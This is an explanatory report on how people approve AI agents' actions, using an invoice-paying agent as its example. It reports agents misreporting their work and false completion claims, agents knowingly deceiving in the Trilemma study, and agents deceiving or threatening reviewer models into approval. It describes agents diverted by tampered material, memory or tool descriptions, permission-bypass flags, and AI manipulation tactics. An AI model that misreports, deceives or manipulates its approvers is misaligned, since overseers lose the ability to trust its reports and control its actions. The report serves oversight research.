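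None of these methods supports the third claim. A fingerprint scan gives the same result even if she hasn't checked the invoice. Showing her the consequences of a payment gives her a better chance of understanding it, but the bank receives the same approval whether or not she does.

### What strong authentication did to payment fraud

European payments are a large test of how much this matters. Since 2020, EU rules have required strong customer authentication for electronic payments, with some exemptions. The payer has to prove her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is. For online payments, the rules also require "dynamic linking", which means the authentication code is valid only for the amount and payee she specified. The rules therefore cover the first two claims.

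The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EU's banking authority (EBA) and central bank (ECB), uses data from payment companies across the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighboring countries). Reported fraud came to €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

Strong authentication seems to reduce card fraud. Within the EEA in 2024, card payments without it had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. When the merchant's side of the payment was outside the EEA, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. Fraud was also about 17 times more common on card payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, than on domestic ones. Purchases abroad differ from domestic ones in other ways too, so the rules can't explain the whole difference. But all the comparisons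 favor strong authentication, which fits how card fraud usually works. In more than 90% of card fraud by value, the criminal places the order himself, often with stolen card details, and can't easily supply the cardholder's phone or fingerprint.

By contrast, credit transfers, the kind of payment a firm uses for its suppliers, had a higher fraud rate with strong authentication than without it. The EBA and ECB give a convincing reason. Banks mostly skip the check on low-risk transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, so the riskier ones remain in the group with the check. The comparison therefore doesn't show that authentication fails to protect transfers, or how much it helps.

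The way criminals steal through transfers is more revealing. In 2023, manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of transfer fraud by value. In 2024 it accounted for 74%. In these cases the account holder makes the payment herself because somebody has deceived her, for example by posing as her bank. The report's totals allow a rough split:

| Fraudulent credit transfers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
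| The payer was manipulated | about €1.3 billion | about €1.9 billion |
| All other methods | about €0.7 billion | about €0.7 billion |

All of the growth in transfer fraud came from payers whom criminals had deceived. Transfer fraud by other methods, including the impersonation that authentication is designed to stop, didn't grow. Transfers by deceived payers made up over 40% of all reported payment fraud in 2024. The EBA (2025) press release concludes that strong authentication remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers will need new defenses.

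The data establish that a genuine person can approve a payment to a criminal, and that this happens on a very large scale. It is plausible that authentication pushed criminals from stealing credentials to deceiving people, but the report covers only 2022 to 2024, after the rules took effect, so it has no earlier period for comparison. The report also warns against reading too much into trends over three years.

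### Who pays when the proof is genuine

Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards. The EBA attributes this mainly to scams in which people made the payments themselves. Strong proof of identity can therefore work against the person who gave it. If the bookkeeper's fingerprint is on record for a wrong payment, the firm may find it harder to argue that it never authorized the transfer. The law on this is still developing, and the EBA and ECB acknowledge that valid authentication doesn't automatically make a payment authorized.

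Banks may let a customer give a standing permission by using strong authentication once to put a payee on a trusted list. Later payments to that payee can then skip strong authentication. According to the report, the 2024 fraud rate for these transfers was about 0.004% by value, compared with 0.001% for credit transfers overall. Both rates are tiny, and the difference may be partly because people use trusted lists for unusual kinds of payment. Still, the bookkeeper shouldn't assume that a payee is safe just because she proved her identity when she added it.

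The 2024 figures don't separate out payments prepared by AI agents, so they can't show whether agents make this kind of fraud more or less common. An agent could help prevent it by comparing each invoice with earlier ones from the same supplier. But if a criminal sends the firm a convincing invoice with a changed account number, the agent may treat it as genuine and request the payment. The bookkeeper then gets a request from software she uses every day, for an amount she expects and a supplier she knows. She approves it on her own phone, the bank makes the payment she approved, and the money goes to the criminal.

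A check against independent information can catch some of these payments. Since October 2025, EU rules have required most banks and other payment companies in the euro area to offer "verification of payee", which compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account before a transfer. If the bookkeeper's phone displayed the result next to the amount, she would see that the new account doesn't belong to Miller Ltd. She would get no warning if the agent paid Miller Ltd for work that Miller & Sons did, because the name and the account would match.

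## Risk acknowledgements and waiting periods

Before the invoice agent can request any payment, somebody at the firm has to turn payments on. At that point the software may ask the bookkeeper to tick a box labeled "I understand the risks". Her fingerprint can prove that she ticked it, but the tick can serve three different purposes:

| Purpose | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|
| Informing her | She can say afterwards what the agent may now do and what could go wrong |
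| Slowing her down | She drops a change that she would have regretted |
| Recording who accepted responsibility | The firm can establish later who agreed, when, and to which text |

Only the record is certain, because the software stores the answer whether or not she read the statement.

### What agent products ask for

Users can turn off Claude Code's permission prompts by starting the program with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic describes working this way as unsafe in most situations. The screen on which users accept responsibility appears only once, but they see the warning in the option's name each time they type it. The equivalent option in Codex, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, also has a warning in its name, but the menu label "Full Access" doesn't mention the danger.

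Claude Code's screen hardly slows the user down, and it can't describe a particular loss. An invoice agent's software could be more specific because it has access to the limits the bookkeeper is about to set. For example, it could display a warning that the agent will be able to pay any supplier up to €1,500 a week without her approval, and that the bank may not recover a wrong payment.

The evidence on whether risk acknowledgements work comes from consent dialogs, cookie banners and investment websites. No participants in these studies were asked to widen an AI agent's permissions. The agent experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan tested other things, mainly approvals of single actions.

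### Dialogs that look like license agreements

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an early field experiment on consent dialogs, in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of 12 versions of a typical dialog. A smaller share of users consented when the request was polite or when the button text made clear that the decision was voluntary, although findings in social psychology had suggested the opposite.

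Böhme and Köpsell argue that software license agreements have trained people to blindly accept dialogs that look similar. Users see these agreements constantly and can't continue without accepting them. The habit is less likely to carry over to a dialog that reads like a real question.

By this reasoning, "I accept the risks and wish to continue" is poor wording for turning on payments. The question "Should the agent be able to pay suppliers without asking you?", with the answers "Yes" and "No, keep asking me", looks less like a license agreement. The experiment suggests that such wording changes how many people agree, but a lower rate of consent doesn't prove that people understood more.

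Extra effort can also push people toward the riskier choice. In *Designing Consent*, Lin randomized the cookie banners people saw on websites. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative design, and placing options behind extra clicks strongly influenced what they chose. An agent's settings should therefore make it easy to return to more frequent prompts.

### Whether "I understand" adds understanding

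The closest test of an "I understand" box comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). For Farghly, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Pausing, reading, and reflecting*, 4,008 people imagined investing £200 through a mock crowdfunding site and then answered six questions about the risks. The control group saw an ordinary page. The other groups also saw a short summary of the main risks, in some cases with added friction:

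- One group had to tick two boxes, confirming that they could lose all their money and that nobody would protect them if the investment failed.
- Another had to type the amount they were prepared to lose and a statement that they had no protection.
- The last group typed the same things and then saw a pop-up warning addressed to them, with a prominent button leading to more information.

The summary alone raised the share of correct answers by 8.3 percentage points, from about 55%. Neither ticking nor typing improved on it significantly. The pop-up group did better than all the others, scoring 14.1 points above the control group. Further analysis suggested that the pop-up helped mainly by getting people to open the extra information. In the pop-up group, 59% opened it, compared with 12% in the control group.

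The checkboxes may even have discouraged reading. About 37% of the people who had to tick them opened the extra information, significantly fewer than in the group that saw only the summary. Perhaps ticking a box that says "I understand" makes people feel they are done with the subject, though the trial didn't test why.

Specific information seems to be the useful part of a risk warning. *Mitigating Vulnerability* (Us-Salam, 2025) reports a similar result from a randomized online trial by Ireland's central bank, in which people saw simulated promotions for stocks and crypto assets. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto investors need more detailed warnings about risks involved* (2025), people perceived notably more risk when the warning was detailed and specific. One version of the warning told them not to invest unless they were prepared to lose all their money.

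Many people remain mistaken even after reading good information. Belton, Sheth and colleagues (2025) told some of the 10,817 participants in an FCA experiment which protections they would and wouldn't have if crypto became regulated (*Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making*). The explanation helped, but many still expected protections they had just read they wouldn't have. Similarly, a bookkeeper could read that the bank may not recover a payment and still assume it will.

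### Answers that people have to support

UK rules let firms promote certain high-risk investments only to people who declare themselves wealthy or experienced enough. Another FCA trial, *To certify or not to certify* (Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues, 2022), measured what 8,094 people did when given a reason to make this declaration falsely. Participants each had 3,000 coins, worth 30 pence, and only those who declared themselves eligible could invest for a chance at up to 30,000 coins.

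A separate survey suggested that about 16% of such people were really eligible. The trial added one step at a time to the declaration, so each group also went through all the steps listed above its own. These shares follow from the published differences:

| Step added | Declared themselves eligible |
|---|---|
| Type "I agree" and the date | 52.5% |
| Tick the criterion they met | 47.3% |
| Enter evidence, such as their income | 33.7% |
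| Read a simpler text with clearer risks | 34.2% |
| Wait 15 seconds | 33.3% |
| Tick "I accept" on a separate page of risks | 36.5% |

When people only had to type "I agree", more than three times as many got through as were probably eligible. Asking for evidence made the largest difference. Clearer text, a 15-second delay and a page of risks had no significant further effect.

The last group's result also depends heavily on people who gave up. About 30% of that group dropped out, compared with 7.5% of the control group. Gilchrist and colleagues counted dropouts as not declaring themselves eligible, which is reasonable because someone who abandons a real application can't invest. Among those who finished, by a rough calculation, 53% of the last group declared themselves eligible, compared with 57% of the control group. The full set of steps may have worked mostly by tiring people until they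 quit, which would also turn away some who qualified.

Some people probably invented their evidence, since nobody checked it. When the researchers asked about income at the end, 6.5% of people in the groups that had to enter evidence reported more than £72,000, compared with 2.5% in the survey. The researchers suspect that people who had exaggerated to pass were staying consistent with their earlier claims. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, suggests that asking for evidence may work by making it harder to lie and still think well of oneself, or simply by adding hassle. It also cautions that the investments were hypothetical.

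An alarming label didn't help either. Renaming the "high net worth" category "no protection" raised declarations by 3.7 points, possibly because people could no longer tell that they didn't qualify. This is a reason to doubt that a word like "dangerously" deters many people by itself.

Firms can also undermine a demanding question. The FCA visited a sample of crypto firms for *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024). When customers entered a figure outside the permitted range, some firms' software encouraged them to change it and kept no record of the original. The answers to some knowledge tests were easy to guess, for instance because the correct one was always much longer than the others. An agent's maker has a similar temptation to weaken a test, because a customer who fails can't use the feature.

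For the invoice agent, it may be best to ask for an answer that the software then enforces. For example, the software could ask the bookkeeper for the most the firm could afford to lose in a week, and the bank could use that amount as the agent's spending cap. In the crowdfunding trial, typing such an amount added little to people's understanding, but a cap would limit the loss whether or not the bookkeeper understood the risk.

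### A day's wait for crypto buyers

A waiting period doesn't depend on the person reading anything. It gives urgency time to fade and lets the person talk to somebody with no stake in the decision. Gilchrist and colleagues' 15-second delay is a poor test of this, because when it ends the person is still looking at the same offer, and anyone pressing them to accept is still there.

The FCA requires a much longer wait for crypto purchases. The rule took effect in October 2023, though firms that asked for more time had until January 2024. When a new customer asks for an offer she can respond to directly, the firm must wait at least 24 hours before showing it. It must then give her equally prominent options to go ahead or leave. When announcing the rule, an FCA director said research showed that many people regret hasty decisions, according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include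 ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*.

Every firm in the FCA's review had introduced the 24-hour wait, but several gave customers no clear option to leave at the end, or made that option less prominent. Some accepted deposits during the wait without first explaining the withdrawal fee, which gives customers a reason to continue. Others mentioned the wait only late in the process, which the FCA warns can frustrate people.

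The review covers compliance. It doesn't report how many customers left after the 24-hour wait, or whether those who stayed made better decisions, so the case for the wait still rests on reasoning about regret.

The FCA (2026) will remove UK-issued stablecoins, crypto assets designed to hold a steady value, from the investments these rules cover. A&O Shearman's *Final rules for new UK crypto regime* attributes the change to the stablecoins' lower risk. The new regime should start on October 25, 2027, according to Freshfields' *Set in stone* (2026). Agents' permissions could also depend on risk, with a wait before payments but none before draft reminders.

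### Google's process for unverified apps

Google designed a waiting period for people who have a criminal on the phone. Scammers frighten their victims, stay on the line and talk them through switching off security settings. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, describes what an Android user must now do before installing apps from developers whose identity Google hasn't verified:

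1. She turns on developer mode in the phone's settings, which prevents her from removing the protection with one tap.
2. She confirms that nobody is coaching her.
3. She restarts the phone and proves her identity again. The restart cuts off a phone call or remote connection through which a scammer could be watching.
4. She waits one day, then confirms the change with her fingerprint, face or PIN.
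5. She confirms that she understands the risks, and allows such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

Google had said earlier, in Android Developers' *Android developer verification*, that it was designing the process "specifically to resist coercion". Each step removes something a scammer relies on, except perhaps the second, because he can tell his victim how to answer. The restart and the wait are stronger because they change her situation without requiring her to recognize the scam. He could still call back the next day, but she would have had time to tell somebody about the call.

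Forsythe explains the design but does not report a test of it, and the process is still new. The rollout started in August, according to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026), before enforcement begins in four countries on September 30.

The process leaves two gaps that matter for agents. A user completes it only once, and afterwards sees just a warning with an "Install Anyway" button for each unverified app. Someone who completed it for a harmless app last month therefore has no waiting period to protect her if a scammer calls today. The seven-day option limits this risk, just as an expiry date limits the risk of giving an agent permission.

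Google also exempts apps installed through ADB, a tool that developers run from a connected computer. A scammer would find it hard to talk a frightened person through typed commands, so the exemption may add little risk. But an agent that can run commands on that computer could install the app itself. A waiting period for agents therefore has to cover routes that are easy for software, even if people find them difficult.

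### What waiting costs

Most people who go through these processes are not victims. *Google Unveils Its "Advanced Flow" for Unverified Third-Party App Installation* describes Google's steps as a series of hoops. A hobbyist who wants to try a friend's app has to wait until the next day. Google reduces the burden by imposing the delay once instead of for every app. It also offers students and hobbyists free accounts for sharing their apps with up to 20 devices.

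If the invoice firm's agent had to wait a day before each payment, it would be nearly useless for urgent bills. But a day's wait before a 12-week payment permission takes effect uses up one day in 84. The bookkeeper can pay urgent bills herself in the meantime, because the wait holds back only the agent's new authority. The same delay would make sense before anyone raises the spending cap or turns off approval prompts for payments, but not before anyone reduces the agent's authority.

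A waiting period helps most when somebody is rushing the person who approves an agent's new permission. Suppose a caller posing as a supplier's finance director tells her that the firm will lose a delivery unless the agent can pay new accounts that afternoon. If she has to wait until the next day, she may call the supplier on its usual number in the meantime. Waiting helps less if she has misunderstood how far the permission extends, because she will probably still misunderstand it the next day.

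The permission also shouldn't start automatically when the day-long wait ends, because then the wait would only postpone a decision the bookkeeper made under pressure. The UK crypto rule and Google's process both require a second decision. The agent's request should likewise lapse unless she comes back and confirms the change with the exact limits on the screen.

### Who carries the blame

Ticking a checkbox can bind a person to terms they haven't read. *Consumers Who Don't Read "Clickwraps" Are Still Bound By Them*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses Toth v. Everly Well, a US case in which a customer who bought a test kit said she never read the terms. The court held that the checkbox gave her proper notice and "secured meaningful assent". The court asked whether a reasonable user would have understood from the website that the terms applied, so her actual understanding didn't decide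 the matter.

The dispute was about contract terms, including arbitration, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent sends money to the wrong account. That depends on the contract, the country and the kind of customer. But it does show that a ticked box can be good evidence of agreement in court, even though similar "I understand" boxes in the FCA trial added no measurable understanding.

There is a fair case for recording that a firm accepted the risk. An agent's maker can't know which suppliers the firm is in dispute with or how much money the firm can afford to lose. The firm also chooses to hand over the work, and it benefits from the time saved. After an accident, the record helps establish who widened the agent's permissions, which protects a bookkeeper if a colleague did it.

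The argument is weaker for risks that the person accepting them couldn't judge. The maker knows how often its agent oversteps its limits and how often its automated review fails to catch it, while the bookkeeper has at most a published average from other people's work. If the owner told her to set up the agent, she also may not have been free to refuse. It seems reasonable to hold the firm responsible for the limits it chose, and the maker for software that exceeds them. A general acknowledgement makes responsibility harder to divide this way because it specifies no limits.

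People and models can also easily read too much into an earlier approval. Anthropic's reviewing model did this when it treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one. After a wrong payment in June, a manager looking for someone to blame could do the same with a box the bookkeeper ticked in March. The record should therefore include the text she saw, the permission she granted and its limits, so that nobody can later claim she approved more than she did.

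For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight that a ticked acknowledgement box does not provide. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

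Article 14 wouldn't normally apply to an agent that pays invoices, because it covers only high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act as passed in 2024 applies its requirements for those uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so a firm planning a high-risk system should check which date is in force.

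## When the agent influences the person who approves

An AI agent has much more influence over a request for its own approval than a dangerous website has over a browser's warning. The agent may write the explanation that the person reads, the request appears whenever the agent reaches that step, and a person with doubts will often raise them with the agent. With a browser warning, the browser supplies the text and controls when it appears, and the website can't respond.

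Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay Miller Ltd €1,900 into a new account. The bookkeeper asks why the account has changed, and the agent replies within seconds that Miller Ltd has switched banks and confirmed the change by email. The only evidence for this plausible answer may be an email from a criminal. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that a person can have the authority to stop a system and still lack the information she needs to use that authority.

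An honest but overconfident agent could give this answer because it took the email at face value. So could an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions, or one with its own aim that the payment would serve. The bookkeeper would read the same sentence in all three cases, but the evidence for some of these cases is much stronger than for others.

### Agents that overstate their own work

Plenty of evidence shows that agents misreport their work without any sign of a hidden aim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place, leaving the user's request unfinished. In 56 claims, an agent treated a partial check as proof that something worked. An invoice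 agent would do the same if it compared an invoice's total with the order and reported that it had "verified the invoice". The bookkeeper might assume that the agent had also checked the account number.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of failed delegation. In 10.3% of the reports, an agent misrepresented what it had done. This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their actions.

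AI companies now check for this behavior themselves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes several of their system cards, or safety reports. Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. The same paper cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes.

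These admissions are credible because the companies have no obvious reason to exaggerate. But they mostly concern reports on finished coding work, whereas an approval request describes something the agent hasn't done yet. The admission about subordinate agents is the most relevant to the invoice firm. If one agent reads the invoices and another requests the payments, the second could tell the bookkeeper that the account number matches the firm's records when neither has checked.

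An agent can also make a false report without lying. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that regrades an agent's work and compares the result with the agent's claim of success. A mismatch shows that the claim was false, but not that the agent "knew" it was.

### A compromised agent and 303 people

Many experiments show that attackers can divert agents. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when the agent they are working with has been diverted. They recruited 303 people online, of whom 89% had at least a bachelor's degree and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person took on a role, such as a hiring manager, and completed three tasks with an agent's help.

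The researchers had compromised the agent in all nine tasks. They had tampered with material the agent read in five tasks, with its memory in three, and with the description of a tool it used in one. As a result, the agent might favor the wrong job candidate, miscalculate a patient's depression score or recommend harmful software. In their instructions, the researchers encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks and didn't mention that the study was about security.

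Each participant saw one of three warnings. Some saw a single notice about possible risks at the start. Others saw a small reminder next to each of the agent's replies. The rest saw an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. After the tasks, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing a risk.

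| Warning | Participants in the results | Noticed a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 183 | 8.6% |
| Reminder next to each reply | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25.0% |

Far fewer could describe what had gone wrong. Correct identification rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the interrupting alert. Even with that alert, the best of the warnings, people were unaware of any problem three times out of four.

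The percentages appear to be shares of tasks rather than people. For example, 183 people completed 549 tasks, and 8.6% matches 47 of those tasks but no whole number of those people. Of the 303 participants, 85 noticed something.

The unequal groups are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues write that random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results tables show 183, 60 and 60, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If assignment wasn't random, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. It is plausible that interruptions help, since older research on warnings also suggests they do, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

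The study also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the notice at the start had any effect. Only 24% of the people shown that notice remembered seeing it. A product that used the interrupting alert would need a detector good enough to recognize suspicious output. The study also measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they would have refused a particular request.

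### Easy checks and hard checks

The benefit of interrupting people varied widely between tasks:

| Task | What the compromised agent did | Noticed with the notice | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Made up its sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Write a cover letter | Spelled a word oddly | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer email | Sent private information to an outsider and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |
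| Choose transport | Overstated a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much effort checking takes. A person can see an odd spelling in the letter itself, but she has to look up the price elsewhere to catch the wrong fare, and reconstruct what the agent did with her mail to catch the leak. An alert can make her stop, but it doesn't give her the missing fact. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is about three people. The explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it by varying only the difficulty of checking.

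The invoice agent's most dangerous mistakes resemble the hard tasks, because the bookkeeper can't tell a fraudulent account number from a genuine one without another record.

Technical skill did not appear to help people notice attacks. IT professionals noticed them about three to four percentage points less often than other participants under each warning. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. People's confidence in their ability to spot problems didn't predict whether they noticed the attack either. Those who trusted the agent's answers less during the task noticed attacks 23% of the time, compared with 7% for the others, but some of them may have lost trust because they noticed something wrong.

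### Warnings that raise trust

Li and colleagues found that some participants who missed the attack trusted AI agents more at the end of the study than at the beginning, particularly those who saw the reminders or the interrupting alerts. One IT professional who hadn't noticed the attack said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These people had taken the warning as evidence that the system was protecting them.

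The user ratings point to the same problem. Among people who saw the interrupting alert, those who missed the attack rated the system more pleasant on average (4.59) than those who noticed something (3.96). Li and colleagues interpret the high ratings as a sign that people value useful interruptions. That may be true, but the alert had failed to help the group that gave the higher ratings. A company that judged its approval dialogs by customer satisfaction could end up choosing the ones that reassure people most.

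A vague warning is probably more likely to have this effect than a specific one. A bookkeeper who reads "AI can make mistakes, so please review this payment" learns that somebody has thought about safety, but she has a reason to telephone the supplier if the warning is "This account number differs from the one you paid in May." This is a reasonable inference, but Li and colleagues didn't compare these kinds of wording.

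They also suggest using simulated attacks as training. More than 90% of the people who noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts said they would be more careful in future. Intentions are weak evidence of later behavior, but a firm could check whether the bookkeeper is more careful by planting false requests in their ordinary work.

### Agents with aims of their own

There is much less evidence that agents mislead their users to pursue aims of their own. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it hadn't seen this in practice. In most experiments that show deception, the researchers gave the agent its aim.

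*Trilemma* (2026) comes closer, because nobody told the agents to lie. The agents posted messages on behalf of employees, some of whom privately refused to work with a certain colleague. The agents had to keep such reasons confidential and still get the employee the right assignment, which made it tempting to invent an excuse, and 30 agents made false claims. In 21 of these cases, the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the claim was false, then sent it.

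The researchers then added an instruction to be honest. Almost the same number of agents, 28, made false claims, but only 12 acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. The instruction seems to have changed the reasoning more than the messages. A firm would therefore gain little by telling its agent to be honest, and a monitor that searched the agent's reasoning for admissions would find fewer.

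Even here, the agents were serving employees' goals. The experiment shows that conflicting instructions can lead an agent to deceive others knowingly, in the sense that the agent describes the deception in its reasoning. It doesn't show an agent developing a separate goal and deceiving its own user to achieve it. A firm should take that possibility seriously mainly because agents' ability to mislead people is already well established, and an agent would need only a reason to use it.

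### How well AI persuades people

In controlled trials, AI systems are now better than skilled people at changing minds in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 percentage points further than the elite debaters did. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers.

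The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that likewise found factual richness mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual.

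This suggests limiting an agent's explanation in an approval dialog to a sentence or two. That would only partly solve the problem, because the limited AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The model discussed public policy, investments or health supplements while pursuing a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose the riskier fund. The researchers told some versions to use manipulative tactics and others to pursue the goal without deceiving.

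In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the replies contained manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% did when the researchers hadn't. An agent told only to get a payment approved may therefore sometimes resort to pressure, even without instructions to manipulate. But more manipulation didn't reliably mean more success. On policy, the versions with and without manipulative instructions both changed people's views more than static information cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On health, the version without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards on some measures and worse on one.

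*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a trial that is closer to a decision about a specific action. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book through a search page or a chat with an AI model. A fifth of the books had been randomly marked as sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Placed them high in the search results | 22.4% |
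| Placed them first in the chat, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| The model argued for them | 61.2% |
| The model argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The model argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% |

The model's arguments had a large effect, whereas the position of the books made little difference. Telling people about the promotion didn't significantly reduce its effect, which is another reason to doubt that a general warning that the agent may be biased would help. When the model hid its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% reported any bias.

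Choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. People who care so little about a choice are presumably easier to steer than a bookkeeper responsible for the firm's money.

### Trust without feedback

A person who works with the same agent every day might learn when to believe it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by having people discuss difficult reasoning questions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser argued for the correct answer in the early conversations, and for others it argued for the wrong one every time. The researchers then measured how often the adviser persuaded people in a final conversation.

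When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a helpful adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The researchers don't regard this 10-point difference as evidence that unhelpful advisers persuade better, but people without feedback had failed to learn which advisers to trust.

The questions were so hard that people in a preliminary test did no better than guessing, so relying on advice was sensible. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when the participant had been very confident of her own answer. A bookkeeper who knows her suppliers has more to go on, but she may not learn of a wrong payment for weeks, and until then the agent's record looks perfect.

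### Talking a reviewer into approval

No published study seems to have measured how often an agent can persuade a user to approve an action she should refuse. The persuasion trials measured opinions, donations, answers to questions and choices of products. A payment dialog is different because it concerns one defined action, often with records available, and the person may know that her job is to look for mistakes. These differences could make the bookkeeper harder to persuade, but habit and time pressure could make her easier to persuade or make persuasion unnecessary.

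The closest measurement uses an AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent asked another to approve a plan for handling personal data, a piece of code or a research report. Each request had a flaw that gave the reviewing agent grounds to refuse. The researchers told the requesting agent to win approval through honest persuasion, deception or threats.

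| Instruction to the requesting agent | Rise in the approval rate |
|---|---|
| Deceive | 31 percentage points |
| Persuade without lying | 19 points |
| Threaten | 6 points |

All the models tested turned some refusals into approvals. Part of the rise in approvals came from persistence rather than clever argument, because an agent with one of these instructions could keep arguing after a refusal, while a conversation in the comparison group ended with the reviewer's first decision. The effect is still relevant because real agents can often ask again too.

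These results support Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's messages and explanations from its reviewing model, but they can't be used to estimate the effect on human reviewers. A human reviewer may know things the model doesn't. She may also get annoyed by the third request and either stop the agent or approve the request just to avoid another one.

### Following the agent's path

An agent can also influence a person just by determining what she looks at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. The manipulation came from the websites, not the agent. For example, a box to share the user's data was already ticked. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks by themselves and oversaw recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing eight others.

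The paper's text reports that people avoided manipulation more often as overseers in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a decline in two. Some improvements were large. For example, 80% of people avoided the ticked box as overseers, compared with 33% when working alone. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the figures for individual tasks are rough.

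Much of the improvement came from caution. People often stopped the task because the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and not because they recognized the manipulation. They noticed manipulation less often when overseeing the agent than when working alone, reporting none in 66% of tasks compared with 59%. Several had looked only at the product or page the agent had chosen.

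In an earlier test without human overseers, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask its user about the other five. In those five tasks, the people overseeing it avoided the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time. Asking a person did not guarantee a good outcome, even when the agent was right to ask. Participants could approve by letting the recording play, so a dialog that required an answer might have worked better.

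The invoice agent could narrow the bookkeeper's attention in the same way. If it shows her the suspicious email as evidence, she may study the email and never open the supplier's record. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar habit among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

### Taking the explanation away from the agent

The most direct defense is to have independent software describe the action. Hossain and colleagues' ledger does this using recorded events. *Approve What, Exactly?* tests a simpler version, an approval card that a separate program writes from the exact tool call. The card can include the agent's explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted.

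In one test, the user asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outside address and left this out of its description. Fifteen language models reviewed the request. All of them approved it when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the independent card, which named both recipients. Across all the tests with these models, the card raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

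The reviewers in these tests were all models, and they compared the card with the task every time. A tired human bookkeeper may not read the card at all. The results still show that the agent's description can leave out the one fact a reviewer needs, and that independent software can restore it.

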